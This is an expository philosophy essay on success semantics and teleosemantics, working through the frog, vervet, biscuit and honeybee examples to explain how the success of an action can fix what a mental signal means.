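# Reading the meaning of an agent's internal states from the success of its actions, and the fitness-maximising rule

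## How an action's success can show what a signal means

Philosophers use the word *content* for what a mental state or signal represents as being the case, which can be true or false. A belief that it is raining has content, and so does a monkey's alarm call. Many philosophers would say the same of a burst of activity in an animal's optic nerve. How any of these gets its content is a puzzle. A belief is presumably an arrangement of neurons, and it is hard to see how an arrangement of neurons could be true or false.

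One family of theories explains a signal's meaning through behaviour. Signals prompt actions, and whether an action succeeds depends on how the world is, so perhaps a signal means whatever must be true for the action it prompts to succeed. In *success semantics*, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey's work in the 1920s, an action succeeds when it fulfils the agent's desires. *Teleosemantics*, which Ruth Millikan and David Papineau began to develop in 1984, explains meaning instead by the biological functions of the mechanisms that produce or use the signal.

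Much of the argument has been about the frog described by Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*. It will starve to death surrounded by food that does not move, but will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, including a dangled scrap of meat. To find out what the eye sends to the brain, the experimenters recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve while they used magnets to slide objects around the inside of an aluminium dome. One group of fibres fired when a small dark object entered their patch of the visual field, but not in response to the straight edge of a large one. These fibres did not respond when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, but responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized spot across the photograph. The response disappeared when they fixed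 the spot to the photograph and moved the two together. The experimenters said they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

The frogs in these recordings lay under a moist cloth on a cork platform and did not snap at anything, so the experiment shows what makes the fibres fire but not what the firing causes. Philosophers have filled this gap by supposing that small dark moving things set off a single inner signal, which in turn sets off the tongue. This simplifies a real animal a good deal, but it makes a clear test case for asking what the signal means.

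### Being a representation, and having this content

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* separates the question of why a state counts as a representation at all from why it has the particular content it has. Someone could be sure that the frog's signal represents something without having any idea what. The choice between "fly" and "food" would not arise for someone who doubted that anything in a frog deserves the word "representation".

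On one popular view, a state is a representation only if it stands between two cooperating mechanisms. A *signal* is any state that one mechanism, the *sender*, produces and another, the *receiver*, acts on, whether inside one animal or between two. (Millikan calls these mechanisms the producer and the consumer.) When a beaver slaps its tail on the water and its neighbours dive for cover, the sender and receivers are whole animals. In the frog, the sender is the visual system and the receiver is the set of motor mechanisms that throws out the tongue.

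Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, trace this picture to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1969 used the example of the lantern code of the American Revolution, in which the signal was one lantern if the British came by land and two if by sea. The sexton of the church could see which way the army was coming but could do nothing except hang lanterns, while Paul Revere could prepare the defences but could see only the lanterns. The sexton followed a rule for which sign to give in each state of the world, and Revere followed a rule for how to act on each sign. Together, the two rules matched acts to states, which is what both men wanted.

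Most of the debate has been about content, or what a signal means, and the method that starts from success addresses the same question. It assumes that there is a signal with a sender and a receiver.

### Why the content is not simply the cause

If a signal means whatever causes it, we can't explain how a frog could mistake a lead pellet for a fly. Both flies and pellets set off the frog's signal. Allen's *A Tale of Two Froggies* describes experimenters who find that frogs snap up BBs, the small shot used in air guns, as readily as food, and notes that enough of them could sink a frog. On this theory the signal means "fly or pellet", so it is correct even when the frog snaps up a pellet.

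The same problem arises for people as well as frogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and mistakes it for a cat. If her belief represents whatever always causes beliefs of that type, its content can't be "a cat is present", because a fox has caused one. The content has to be something like "a cat or a small fox is present", which is true. On this account, the cause of any would-be mistake becomes part of what the belief is about, so the belief is never mistaken. This is called the *disjunction problem* because of the "or", and the Encyclopedia's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces it to Jerry Fodor's work of 1984.

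The possibility of error matters because it seems to be part of what representing is. In one sense, smoke means fire only when there is a fire, so this kind of meaning can never be false, whereas beliefs and alarm calls can be. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sums up the common view in the slogan "no possibility of misrepresentation, no representing", though it allows for odd exceptions, such as a representation with the content "something or nothing".

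One proposal is for a causal theory to count only causes that operate in normal conditions. This excludes hallucinogens and blows to the head, and Joan's fox if the light was poor. It helps much less with the frog, since a pellet in good light will set off the signal in a healthy animal. It also doesn't distinguish between causes in the same chain. Even in ideal viewing conditions, a dog causes a pattern on the retina and the pattern causes the thought, and nothing in the theory so far makes the thought about the dog rather than the pattern.

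Another proposal is that a signal means whatever it correlates with most strongly. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, replies that a signal correlates with many things, and that the strongest correlation often gives the wrong content. An internal state that roughly tracks predators may track a certain pattern of shadow on the retina much more closely, but "predator" is the more plausible content. Formal models of signalling raise a related difficulty. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, argue that theorists describing these models rely on something richer than the information a signal carries, especially where false signals are important. More sophisticated causal theories exist, but none has won general agreement.

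Allen makes a further point that clarifies the disjunction problem. Air-gun pellets are a recent invention, and it would be strange if the content of a frog's signal had always included a reference to them. But frogs are indiscriminate, and their ancestors must have snapped at plenty of things that did them no good. We can therefore divide the things that set off the signal into those that were, on the whole, good for frogs to eat and those that were not. "Nutritious and sets off the signal, or not nutritious and sets off the signal" means the same as "sets off the signal", so the "or" is unnecessary. The choice is then between everything that triggers the signal and some narrower class. A theory of content needs a reason to choose the narrower class, and a list of triggers alone doesn't provide one.

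### Working back from success

The frog's behaviour might supply one, because snapping at a fly and snapping at a pellet turn out very differently. In its barest form, the method has five steps:

1. Take a signal, R, and find the receiver that acts on it.
2. Note the behaviour, B, that R prompts.
3. Fix a standard of success, an end E that the behaviour either achieves or does not.
4. Find the condition C in the world that explains why B achieves E when it does.
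5. Interpret R as meaning that C obtains.

The letters come from *Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016). In Papineau's own version, C is the condition that "will ensure that B causes E". C is the *success condition*, the state of the world that makes the behaviour succeed. The standard in step 3 comes from a *purpose function*, which is whatever scores outcomes as better or worse for the system. It might be fitness, the fulfilment of desires, survival or, for a trained neural network, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces).

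Vervet monkeys run into the trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear a second and look down when they hear a third. Suppose an action succeeds when it helps a monkey survive and reproduce. Looking up helps when there is an eagle overhead, but helps very little when there is a snake in the grass. So the second call means "eagle", and by the same reasoning the first means "leopard" and the third "snake".

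Papineau insists that the call's meaning does not depend on what prompts the caller. Suppose vervets also give the eagle call when they see fast-moving clouds and low-flying aeroplanes. The call still means "eagle", because the response to it is still suited to eagles. It would mean "eagle" even if most calls were false alarms, and a simple example with invented numbers shows why monkeys might end up with such a system. If every upward glance loses a monkey 1 unit of fitness and a glance at a real eagle saves it 1,000, looking up is beneficial on average as long as an eagle is present for more than one call in a thousand. The monkeys would therefore do well to respond even if 99 calls in 100 were false. Those 99 glances contribute nothing to the success of looking up, so clouds are not part of what the call means, however often they prompt it.

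The method also avoids a regress that could arise in many accounts of meaning. If a sentence gets its meaning from how people interpret it, and interpreting it means having a certain thought, then that thought needs a source of meaning too. A second thought that interpreted the first would need a third, and so on. On Papineau's account, interpretation can be an action. A vervet interprets the call as "eagle" by looking up, and it doesn't need any further thought about eagles.

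In the frog's case, R is the signal from the eye, B is the snap of the tongue, and we can take E to be getting food. Snapping gets the frog food when there is food within reach, so on this choice of E the signal means roughly "food there, now". When a pellet flies past, the signal fires but there is no food, so the signal is false and the snap is a mistake. The causal theory could not give this result. What a representation is applied to, which some philosophers call its target, is different from its content. Here the target is the pellet and the content is "food", and the error is the mismatch between them, as when someone takes a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street for a cat.

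"Roughly" is needed because Allen is surely right that no English phrase is likely to match the content of a frog's nerve signal exactly. We use English words in inferences and contrasts that have no counterpart in the frog, so "food" is a label for the condition in step 4 and doesn't imply that the frog has our concept of food.

The method allows truth and success to differ on a particular occasion. A frog can snap at a real fly and miss, in which case the signal was true but the action failed. An action can also succeed when the belief behind it is false. Papineau imagines a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream it believes has water in it. The stream has dried up, but the monkey finds a pool halfway there and drinks. Under a crude version of the method, we would explain only why this one trip succeeded, and would have to conclude that the belief was about the pool. Step 4 therefore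 requires an explanation of why behaviour of this kind succeeds when it does. The monkey found the pool by luck, but walking to the stream generally quenches thirst because there is water in the stream.

### Two choices the procedure leaves open

The frog's signal came out as "food" only because of two decisions made along the way, and the procedure itself dictates neither of them.

The first was the standard of success. Getting food was a reasonable end to choose, but so were catching an insect and leaving descendants. It is also unclear who or what should choose. Planer and Godfrey-Smith list four processes that can each keep a sender and a receiver coordinated: natural selection, trial-and-error learning, imitation of the successful, and rational choice. Each has its own standard of success, and these standards can differ. Suppose a man with a diseased stomach drinks a glass of water that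 does nothing for his survival. The drinking succeeds by the standard of his desire for water but fails by the standard of survival. The state that guided his hand to the glass would mean "water" by the first standard and something more like "water that will keep me alive" by the second.

The other decision was which condition to pick once the standard was in place. When snapping fed a frog, there was food within reach. There was also, typically, a fly, a small dark moving thing, and enough oxygen to keep the frog alive. All of these contributed to the success. Success can also come in degrees, which makes the choice harder. In Planer and Godfrey-Smith's example, one act earns 5 points in one state of the world and nothing in the other two, so its success condition is clear enough. Another act earns 2 points in one state and 1 point in each of the others, and it is unclear whether it succeeds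 only in the state where it earns the most or in all three.

Whether a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake depends on which condition matters. It has made a mistake if the condition is the presence of food, but its signal was true if the condition is the presence of a small dark moving thing.

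## Success measured by the agent's desires

Success semantics uses the agent's desires as the standard of success. The idea comes from Frank Ramsey's "Facts and Propositions" (1927), which describes a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after some unpleasant experiences. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if they are poisonous, but otherwise the chicken is missing a meal. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, quotes Ramsey's suggestion that we might give the name "belief that *p*" to "any set of actions for whose utility *p* is a necessary and sufficient condition". The chicken's belief is then true if the caterpillars are poisonous. Ramsey meant this only for simple beliefs and explicitly excluded those that people express in words.

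A single behaviour does not fully determine what the chicken believes. Avoiding the caterpillars would be just as useful if they carried a parasite instead of poison, so the chicken might believe that they are poisonous or only that they are bad to eat. In 1990 the philosopher Jamie Whyte turned Ramsey's suggestion into a general theory. He helped narrow down a belief's content by replacing usefulness with the fulfilment of desires and by considering all the actions the belief could lead to. On Whyte's principle, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that, for *any* desire, the action caused by the belief and that desire will fulfil the desire.

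Suppose Maria believes that there are biscuits in the kitchen cupboard. If she wants something sweet, she will go to the cupboard, and she will succeed even if it contains only chocolate. If she wants to avoid buying biscuits she already has, she will leave them off her shopping list, and she will succeed even if the biscuits are in a tin upstairs. Taken alone, the first desire gives her belief the content "there is something sweet in the cupboard" and the second gives it the content "there are biscuits in the house". The two together still don't determine the right content, because both desires would be satisfied if there were chocolate in the cupboard and biscuits upstairs. But Maria might also want to offer a guest a biscuit, and then going to the cupboard works only if there are biscuits in it. Each new desire can rule out a condition that is too weak to guarantee success, so the principle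 has to mention any desire, not just the one she is acting on.

Maria doesn't need to have all these desires. It only matters what the belief would make her do if she had them. Dokic and Engel (2004) point out in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* that this disposes of a familiar objection to pragmatist theories, that false beliefs are sometimes useful. A false belief can lead to success by luck, as when the thirsty monkey found a pool on its way to the dried-up stream. According to Shojaeenejad (2017) in *Success Semantics*, Whyte's answer is that every false belief would lead to failure if combined with certain desires. If the monkey had wanted to bathe in the stream, the trip would have failed.

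Peter Godfrey-Smith has a different worry, that if success defines content, it is hard to see how content could explain success. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* tries to answer this worry.

### The circle between belief and desire

Whyte's principle explains what Maria believes by what would fulfil her desires. But desires have content too, and a theory meant to explain content in terms of causes and behaviour must also explain what makes a desire one for biscuits rather than chocolate. The obvious answer, modelled on the account of belief, is that a desire is for whatever outcome the actions it motivates would bring about if the beliefs behind them were true. The content of beliefs and the content of desires then depend on each other.

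This kind of circularity isn't necessarily a problem, because philosophers often define a group of things together by their relations to each other. But Shojaeenejad argues that the relations here provide too little information. Without the words "belief" and "desire", the two principles amount to the claim that two kinds of inner state jointly cause behaviour, and that the behaviour gives states of one kind a certain property whenever states of the other kind have another property. We can't tell from this which property is truth and which is fulfilment.

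In 1991 Whyte tried to break the circle by finding some "basic" desires whose content doesn't depend on any belief. Bertrand Russell had suggested that what we want is whatever makes the wanting stop. That can't be right as it stands, because a glass of sour milk can end a desire for food, as Chandler (2006) notes in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*. Whyte therefore added a second condition, borrowed from the psychology of learning. Someone who gets hungry late at night and finds an open restaurant is more likely to go back there the next time, but someone who loses their appetite after drinking sour milk is not more likely to drink it again. On his account, a basic desire is for the outcome that would both end the desire and reinforce the behaviour that led to that outcome.

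Whyte saw that a desire can't simply be for whatever ends it and reinforces the behaviour that led to it, because imitation cherries that taste exactly like real ones would do both for a desire for cherries. To exclude the imitations, Whyte said that a desire is for whatever satisfies it under *normal* conditions, and that conditions are normal if the outcome would go on satisfying the desire however much the agent's senses improved. With a better palate, the eater would notice the imitations and stop enjoying them. Defining "normal" as "usual" wouldn't work, because mistakes might be usual, and defining it as "such that only the right thing satisfies the desire" would assume the answer.

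Anandi Hattiangadi objects that we can't decide what counts as "improved" without already making assumptions about what the agent wants. Shojaeenejad thinks the circularity is less obvious, because we could define an improvement as any increase in the ability to tell things apart, but agrees that the problem comes back. The ability to tell cherries from imitations is relevant to whether someone wants cherries, while the ability to perceive microscopic events is not, and the only apparent reason for counting the first and ignoring the second is that the desire is for cherries. A better palate might also change the desire, so that someone who would now enjoy any cherry comes to want only a particular kind.

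Shojaeenejad's solution is to start with more basic desires, those for experiences. Imitation cherries fulfil a desire for a cherry-like taste just as well as real ones, so there is nothing abnormal to exclude. Desires for tastes and other sensations then give content to a first level of beliefs, those beliefs give content to a second level of desires, and so on until the agent can desire real cherries.

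Any account that starts from the desires reinforcement can identify and works out the others from them must answer an objection that Chandler makes to Whyte's version. Suppose we know from reinforcement that Maria desires chocolate, and we consider a belief that combines with that desire to cause an action. If the belief doesn't combine with any other desires, we can't use it to work out what her other desires are for. If it does, we can't yet work out what the belief is, because Whyte's principle requires its truth to guarantee the fulfilment of every desire it could act with, and we know the content of only one. That leaves no account of desires that reinforcement could never identify, such as the wish to be cremated or the wish that one's distant descendants should prosper.

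Chandler seems right about a procedure that goes strictly one step at a time. Shojaeenejad's levels avoid the difficulty only by changing the principle, so that a belief's content depends on the desires at its own level and not on all desires. That makes the first beliefs vaguer, for the same reason that Maria's belief was vague when she only wanted something sweet. Alternatively, a defender of Whyte could drop the steps and look for contents for all of Maria's beliefs and desires at once, holding the basic desires fixed. This avoids Chandler's objection, but the defender would have to show that only one set of contents fits.

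### Other beliefs, and obstacles nobody thought of

Even if we know what all of Maria's desires are for, having a true belief about the biscuits doesn't guarantee that she will get what she wants. She may be wrong about which cupboard is which. Nanay quotes Simon Blackburn's version of the point, which is that there may be "an indefinite amount of rubbish in her head" that could misdirect her.

Whyte replies that the principle applies first to whole sets of beliefs. When Maria acts on her belief about the biscuits (B1) and goes to fetch one, she also relies on B2, that the cupboard is the one by the window, and B3, that the blue tin is the biscuit tin. When she leaves biscuits off her shopping list, she relies on B1 together with B4, that one packet will last the week, and B5, that nobody is coming to tea. The first action succeeds if B1, B2 and B3 are all true, and the second if B1, B4 and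 B5 are. The truth condition of B1 is what the two success conditions have in common. In practice we would have to compare many more than two actions, but the method is the one we use to solve simultaneous equations, and it is a good answer to Blackburn's objection about rubbish.

Maria can fail to get her biscuit even if all her beliefs are true. Suppose somebody has locked the cupboard. She has never considered whether it might be locked, so she has no false belief about it, but she still can't get the biscuit. Robert Brandom pressed this objection in 1994, writing that "ignorance is no less a threat than error".

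Whyte answered that Maria does have a false belief, because anyone who acts also believes that nothing stands in the way. Nanay replies with a dilemma about what this "no-impediment" belief is. If it is meant to be a belief that people need in order to act, Maria doesn't need it. She can act as long as she doesn't believe that there is an obstacle, even if she doesn't believe that there is none, and people often try things they think might not work. If the belief is instead defined as whatever would guarantee success when added to her other beliefs, the principle is true only by definition.

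González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, thinks the second half of this is too hasty. Even if the extra belief makes the principle trivial for each action, we could still learn something about the other beliefs involved by comparing different actions. So the triviality charge is probably a weaker reason to reject Whyte's reply than the fact that there is little evidence that people have the extra belief.

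John Perry concluded that true beliefs guarantee success only in normal circumstances. Someone who reaches for a glass of water on the Moon may end up with the water all over their face. A false belief about gravity is unlikely to be the cause, since it is hard to believe that everyone who picks up a glass has a view about how strong gravity is. Perry's restriction would also explain the case of the locked cupboard, but only if normal circumstances can be defined as something other than those in which true beliefs lead to success. One candidate is the circumstances to which evolution has adapted the agent, which brings in biological function.

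Dokic and Engel reject the restriction and defend the principle in its original form, which puts everything that success requires into the truth condition, including normal gravity. They recognise that this sounds wrong as a description of what people believe, and try to make it more plausible by analogy with perception. If I look out of the window and see that it is raining, I am in a position to know that my eyes are working, although I didn't need to check them first. Similarly, if I pick up a glass, I am in a position to know that nobody had glued it to the table. This knowledge is *implicit*, meaning that the agent could justifiably form the belief but normally doesn't. So an agent who acts successfully knows implicitly that each possible obstacle was absent, without having to keep a list of them in mind.

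The analogy is ingenious, but it doesn't cover the counterexamples, which were all failures. As González de Prado Salas points out, the success of the action justifies the implicit belief. If I pull at a glued glass and it doesn't move, the experience doesn't entitle me to believe that it wasn't glued. So I don't have the false implicit belief that the principle needs to explain the failure.

González de Prado Salas then argues that success semantics would still be in difficulty even if people did somehow represent the absence of every obstacle, because we would have to separate what a belief is about from this enormous collection of background conditions. One example is the belief that the water in a pot is boiling. Someone who wants pasta will cook it in the pot, which fails if the pasta is rotten. Someone who wants to mark 100°C on a thermometer will put the thermometer in the pot, and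 rotten pasta makes no difference to that. Comparing the two actions lets us remove "the pasta isn't rotten" from the content of the belief. It also removes "the water isn't very salty", since salt raises the boiling point and spoils the measurement but doesn't harm the pasta. Very low air pressure, however, ruins both, because the water boils at a much lower temperature. We could look for a third action that low pressure doesn't affect, but all three may share another obstacle, such as someone knocking over the pot.

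How much this objection matters depends largely on how many things the agent can do. An adult can use boiling water in dozens of ways, so it is hard to think of an obstacle, other than the absence of boiling water, that would make them all fail. González de Prado Salas does offer some imaginative ones, including a wizard whose spell thwarts exactly the actions in question. The objection is much more serious for young children and animals, which is awkward for a theory first illustrated with a chicken. The frog in the standard example only uses its signal to snap, so there is no second action to compare with the first.

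Blackburn offers a weaker principle, which doesn't require truth to guarantee success. On this principle, part of a thought refers to an object if, when actions based on thoughts containing that part succeed, they typically do so at least partly because of something about that object. The locked cupboard is no longer a counterexample, because the principle only concerns what explains success when an action succeeds. This is close to the procedure that gave "food" as the content of the frog's signal.

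Obstacles cause trouble here in another way, because their absence is also part of what explains success. Blackburn hopes to exclude oxygen and gravity because they lie behind every success and so don't help to explain one in contrast to another. González de Prado Salas replies with the case of a bird whose dealings with flying insects all depend on certain atmospheric conditions, but whose hunting for worms under water doesn't. Those conditions are common to all the successes that involve the insect signal but not to all the bird's successes, so Blackburn's contrast won't exclude them. Nor can we easily exclude them as things one wouldn't mention in explaining how a bird caught an insect, since someone who studies the aerodynamics of flight would mention them first. González de Prado Salas doesn't claim that the case is decisive, but it suggests that Blackburn still has to choose among the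 conditions that contribute to success, even if he no longer needs a guarantee of it.

### Half believing something

So far Maria has simply believed that there are biscuits in the cupboard, but many beliefs are weaker than that. Suppose Ida half believes that it will rain, meaning that she thinks it as likely as not. Someone offers her a bet that pays $500 if it doesn't rain and costs her nothing if it does. She would like the money, so she accepts. Her action is guaranteed to fulfil her desire if it doesn't rain. If we apply Whyte's principle to this action, her half belief that it will rain looks like a belief that it won't.

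Restricting the principle to beliefs above a certain strength doesn't solve the problem. The bet is free, so Ida has a reason to take it unless she is completely certain of *p*. If she were 90 per cent sure, the bet would still be worth $50 to her on average, and at 99 per cent it would be worth $5.

Dokic and Engel say that the objection misunderstands the principle, which was meant only for full beliefs. The content of a partial belief is whatever would guarantee the success of the actions it would lead to if it were a full belief. They add that we can't give a belief a degree until we have given it a content, because there has to be something that Ida half believes. Decision theory, which deals with degrees of belief, therefore presupposes that beliefs have content.

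The last point is fair, but it doesn't explain what gives Ida's state its content. The reply appeals to a different state, the one she would be in if she were certain of *p*. To identify that state, we have to know which changes in Ida would count as becoming surer of *p* and which would count as coming to believe something else. We can't identify it as "the one with the content *p*", since that content is what we are trying to explain. A defender might say that it is a stronger version of the same neural state. This could be true, but it is a substantial assumption about brains, and nothing in success semantics supports it. Dokic and Engel themselves accept that most of our beliefs are partial, so on this reply the content of most beliefs would depend on what people would do in a state of certainty that they may never reach.

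### Nanay's retreat to the states that guide movement

Nanay accepts that the theory fails for beliefs but tries to defend it for simpler mental states. To pick up an apple, I have to represent its location to reach in the right direction, its size to open my hand the right amount, and its weight to lift with the right force. Nanay calls the states that represent these properties *pragmatic representations*. They are the mental states that immediately precede an action.

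Nanay argues that these states aren't beliefs, using a demonstration that some science museums offer. You put on goggles that shift everything you see to the left and try to throw a basketball into a basket. You miss the first few throws, then learn to hit it. When you take the goggles off, you miss again and have to relearn the throw. As you relearn it, you see the basket in front of you and your beliefs about where it is stay the same, but whatever is guiding your arm changes. If that state were a belief, it would be a strange one, because it changes while the beliefs it is supposed to rest on do not.

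Nanay also replaces the guarantee with a probability. If a pragmatic representation is correct, the action it guides is more likely to succeed than if it is incorrect:

P(success | correct) > P(success | incorrect)

Any true belief raises the chance of success, provided the agent's other beliefs don't misdirect the action. Nanay requires more: a correct representation must raise the chance of success whatever else is in the agent's mind. A pragmatic representation can meet this stronger condition because it guides the movement directly, with no other beliefs in between to misdirect it. Unforeseen obstacles are no longer a problem either, since even if the apple explodes when I touch it, I was still more likely to get hold of it by reaching to the right place.

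A correct representation of the apple also makes me more likely to succeed in stretching out my arm, which is only part of grasping. Nanay therefore ties the content to the largest action whose chances of success the representation improves in the strong sense. That action is grasping the apple, not lifting it, because a correct representation for grasping won't help me lift the apple if I have the wrong idea about how to lift apples.

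González de Prado Salas applies Nanay's test to a frog that represents a target at a certain place on the right side of its visual field and shoots its tongue at it. The shot is more likely to succeed if the target is at that place, but also if it is somewhere on the right side of the visual field, or even in the same hemisphere of the Earth as the frog. The shot is also more likely to succeed if the target is slightly to the right of where the frog is aiming than if it isn't, because the tongue might stray a little, whereas a target that isn't there could be anywhere else in the universe. Many different conditions therefore pass the test, including some that can't be true together.

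The natural response, choosing the condition that raises the probability of success most, puts the whole list of absent obstacles back into the content, and Nanay had turned to probabilities to get rid of that list. The shot is more likely to succeed if the target is in the right place, there is no gust of wind and no falling leaf gets in the way than if the target is in the right place alone, so the content would have to include all of these conditions. This seems to be a serious problem, and it would also affect Shojaeenejad, who wants to extend Nanay's probabilities from pragmatic representations to whole sets of ordinary beliefs.

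Even if Nanay could solve this problem, the theory would now cover much less. It leaves out Maria's belief about the biscuits, and Nanay says that explaining the content of such beliefs is a separate task. It also no longer uses the desires that narrowed down the content of her belief, since each pragmatic representation is tied to the single action it guides. Nanay considers someone who wants to slap Archibald Leach, which was Cary Grant's original name. Slapping Leach and slapping Grant involve exactly the same movement, so Nanay accepts that the same pragmatic representation guides both, and that it represents where the man's face is but not who he is.

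That is reasonable enough for a slap, but it changes the conclusion about the frog. Snapping at a fly and snapping at a pellet in the same place also involve the same movement. By Nanay's reasoning, the state that guides the tongue would represent where to strike but not whether the thing there is food, so a frog that hit a pellet squarely would not have misrepresented anything.

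## Success measured by biological function

Success semantics can't be applied to an animal that has no desires, and frogs may have none. Papineau cites physiological research suggesting that a frog has no general decision-making system in which beliefs serve desires. The frog uses one channel of visual information to catch prey, another to avoid obstacles and a third to jump away from looming threats, and damage to its visual system can disrupt one of these abilities without the others. Teleosemantics measures success by biological function, so it still applies to the frog, because a frog's eyes and tongue have functions whether or not the frog has desires.

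Biological function might also help with human beliefs. Whyte and Perry both had to appeal to "normal" conditions, and it was hard to see how either could define these without assuming what the theory was meant to explain.

### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but pumping is its function and the sound is a side effect. Most defenders of teleosemantics explain the difference by evolutionary history. Animals whose hearts pumped well survived and reproduced better, which is part of why there are hearts today. The sound made no such contribution. A trait's *selected-effect function* is the effect that explains why natural selection favoured traits of its kind. Some philosophers count only recent selection, since an emu's wings aren't for flying even though its distant ancestors' were.

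A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) treats such cases as the main reason for defining functions historically. If a function were something that a trait can do or tends to do, a heart that couldn't pump would have no function to fail at. Defining its function by what typical hearts can do would require explaining what makes the broken one a heart. Resemblance isn't enough, since a piece of driftwood can look exactly like an oar without being one. Typical members of a type can also fail. For example, most mating displays may not attract a mate.

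Millikan also uses history to define normal conditions. A mouse is disposed to run away from cats, but not if it is under water or has just swallowed cyanide. To set such cases aside as abnormal, Millikan argues, we have to define normal conditions as the ones mice were in when their dispositions actually helped them to survive. Normal conditions can't be the average conditions in the universe, because the average place is nearly empty and close to absolute zero. They can't be the average conditions for mice either, because if we threw every mouse except one into outer space, outer space would become the normal environment for the one we kept. And they can't be the best possible conditions for a mouse, because those wouldn't include any cats. Millikan writes "Normal" with a capital N for the historical sense, in which being under water is Normal for a shark but not for a mouse.

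This definition would help Perry with the person who spills a glass of water on the Moon. People's ways of lifting things developed in the Earth's gravity, so the Moon's gravity isn't Normal for them, and we can establish this without knowing what anybody believes. The definition refers only to past success, and it doesn't mention truth. One drawback of relying on history is that if an exact copy of a mouse formed by chance, the copy would have no functions.

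### Millikan's account, step by step

Millikan (1991), in *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics*, points out that something can fail to be a true representation either by being a false one or by not being a representation at all. Functions offer a way to tell these cases apart. A false alarm has a function that it fails to perform, as a diseased heart does, whereas the sound of wind in the trees has no function.

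The account starts with a sender and a receiver that selection has fitted to each other. Among vervet monkeys, these are the monkey that gives an alarm call and the monkeys that hear it. The calls could help the troop only if they were related to predators and other monkeys responded to them. Learning within a single lifetime can also fit a sender and a receiver to each other.

The next step is to find the receiver's function. Vervets look up when they hear the eagle call. We ask which effect of looking up helps to explain why vervets today respond this way, and the obvious answer is that it helped their ancestors avoid being eaten.

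We then ask how looking up had this effect on the occasions that mattered for selection. Millikan calls the answer a *Normal explanation*. Here it is that a monkey heard the call, looked up, saw the eagle in time and got away. A monkey may also have looked up at a cloud and escaped a predator by a fluke, but such cases aren't part of the explanation. Papineau gives the example of an insect whose camouflage delights a child, and the child's laughter scares away a bird that would have eaten the insect. The camouflage saved the insect's life, but not in the way that explains why insects have camouflage.

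Finally, we look for the condition that the Normal explanation must include. Looking up saved the monkeys only when an eagle was nearby, so the call means that an eagle is nearby. The monkeys also needed oxygen, but they needed it just as much when nobody was calling. Defenders of the account therefore count only conditions specific to the signal. More than one condition may pass this test, which is how the dispute about the frog arises.

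Millikan denies holding that content depends only on the receiver, although many readers have interpreted her that way. Karen Neander has developed a rival theory that starts from the sender.

Millikan also treats the time and place of a signal as part of the signal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with the beaver that slaps its tail on the water. A splash at one end of a pond at noon means danger there at noon, and a splash at the other end an hour later means danger there at that time. So even this simple signal belongs to a large set, and a single rule connects each member of the set to the state of the world it represents.

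The rule matters more in one of Millikan's favourite examples, the dance that a honeybee performs when it returns to the hive from a source of nectar. The bee waggles while moving in a straight line. The angle of this line to the vertical corresponds to the angle at which the other bees should fly relative to the sun, and the length of the line corresponds to the distance. The receivers are the other bees, or the mechanisms in them that respond to the dance, and their function is to get to the nectar. In the past, they got there by following the dance when the nectar was where this rule would place it. A dance therefore means that there is nectar at the distance and in the direction that the rule assigns to that dance.

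A bee may dance for a combination of distance and direction that no bee has danced for before, so the dance's content can't come from explaining past successes with that same dance. Artiga gives the usual answer in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*. Selection favoured a mechanism that produces dances according to a rule relating them to distance and direction, rather than favouring each dance separately, and this rule gives the new dance its content.

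The dance and the alarm call are not much like beliefs, because a belief doesn't settle what to do until it combines with a desire. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan 1995) distinguishes representations that describe what is the case from those that direct what to do. If the contents of a shopping bag don't match an inventory of the bag, the inventory is wrong, but if they don't match a shopping list, the shopper has made a mistake. Millikan argues that some representations both describe and direct, and that they are more primitive than a description and an instruction joined together. The eagle call seems to be one of these, because it is false if there is no eagle and also has the function of making the monkeys look up.

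### Why frequent false alarms don't change the content

Even if 99 eagle calls in 100 were false alarms, the call would keep its meaning. Only the glances at real eagles can explain why looking up spread among the monkeys' ancestors, because the false alarms made looking up less useful to them.

Papineau compares the call to sperm. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, but fertilising an egg is still their function, because the rare successes explain why sperm exist. Normal conditions in Millikan's sense can therefore be very unusual.

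The theory requires only that the signal and the condition occurred together often enough for the receiver to benefit, so the signal may never have been reliable. A signal can also keep its content after the condition stops occurring. If eagles became extinct tomorrow, every later eagle call would be false, but the calls would still mean "eagle" because the history that gave them that meaning would be the same. The calls might eventually lose that meaning if only recent selection counts.

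### Papineau's version: desires first, then beliefs

Papineau originally kept the structure of success semantics but used selection to explain what desires are for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held in 1993 that a desire is satisfied when it has the effect it is biologically supposed to have, which is the effect for which natural selection or learning favoured the desire or the ability to form desires of that type. A belief's truth condition is then, roughly as on Whyte's principle, the condition that would guarantee that the actions it causes satisfy the desires behind them.

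Suppose I want food, and this desire, together with some belief, makes me go to the fridge. My desire is for food because getting food is the effect that selection favoured it for. Going to the fridge will satisfy the desire if there is food in the fridge, so my belief is that there is food in the fridge. This avoids the circle that troubled Whyte, because the desire's history gives it a content independently of the content of my beliefs.

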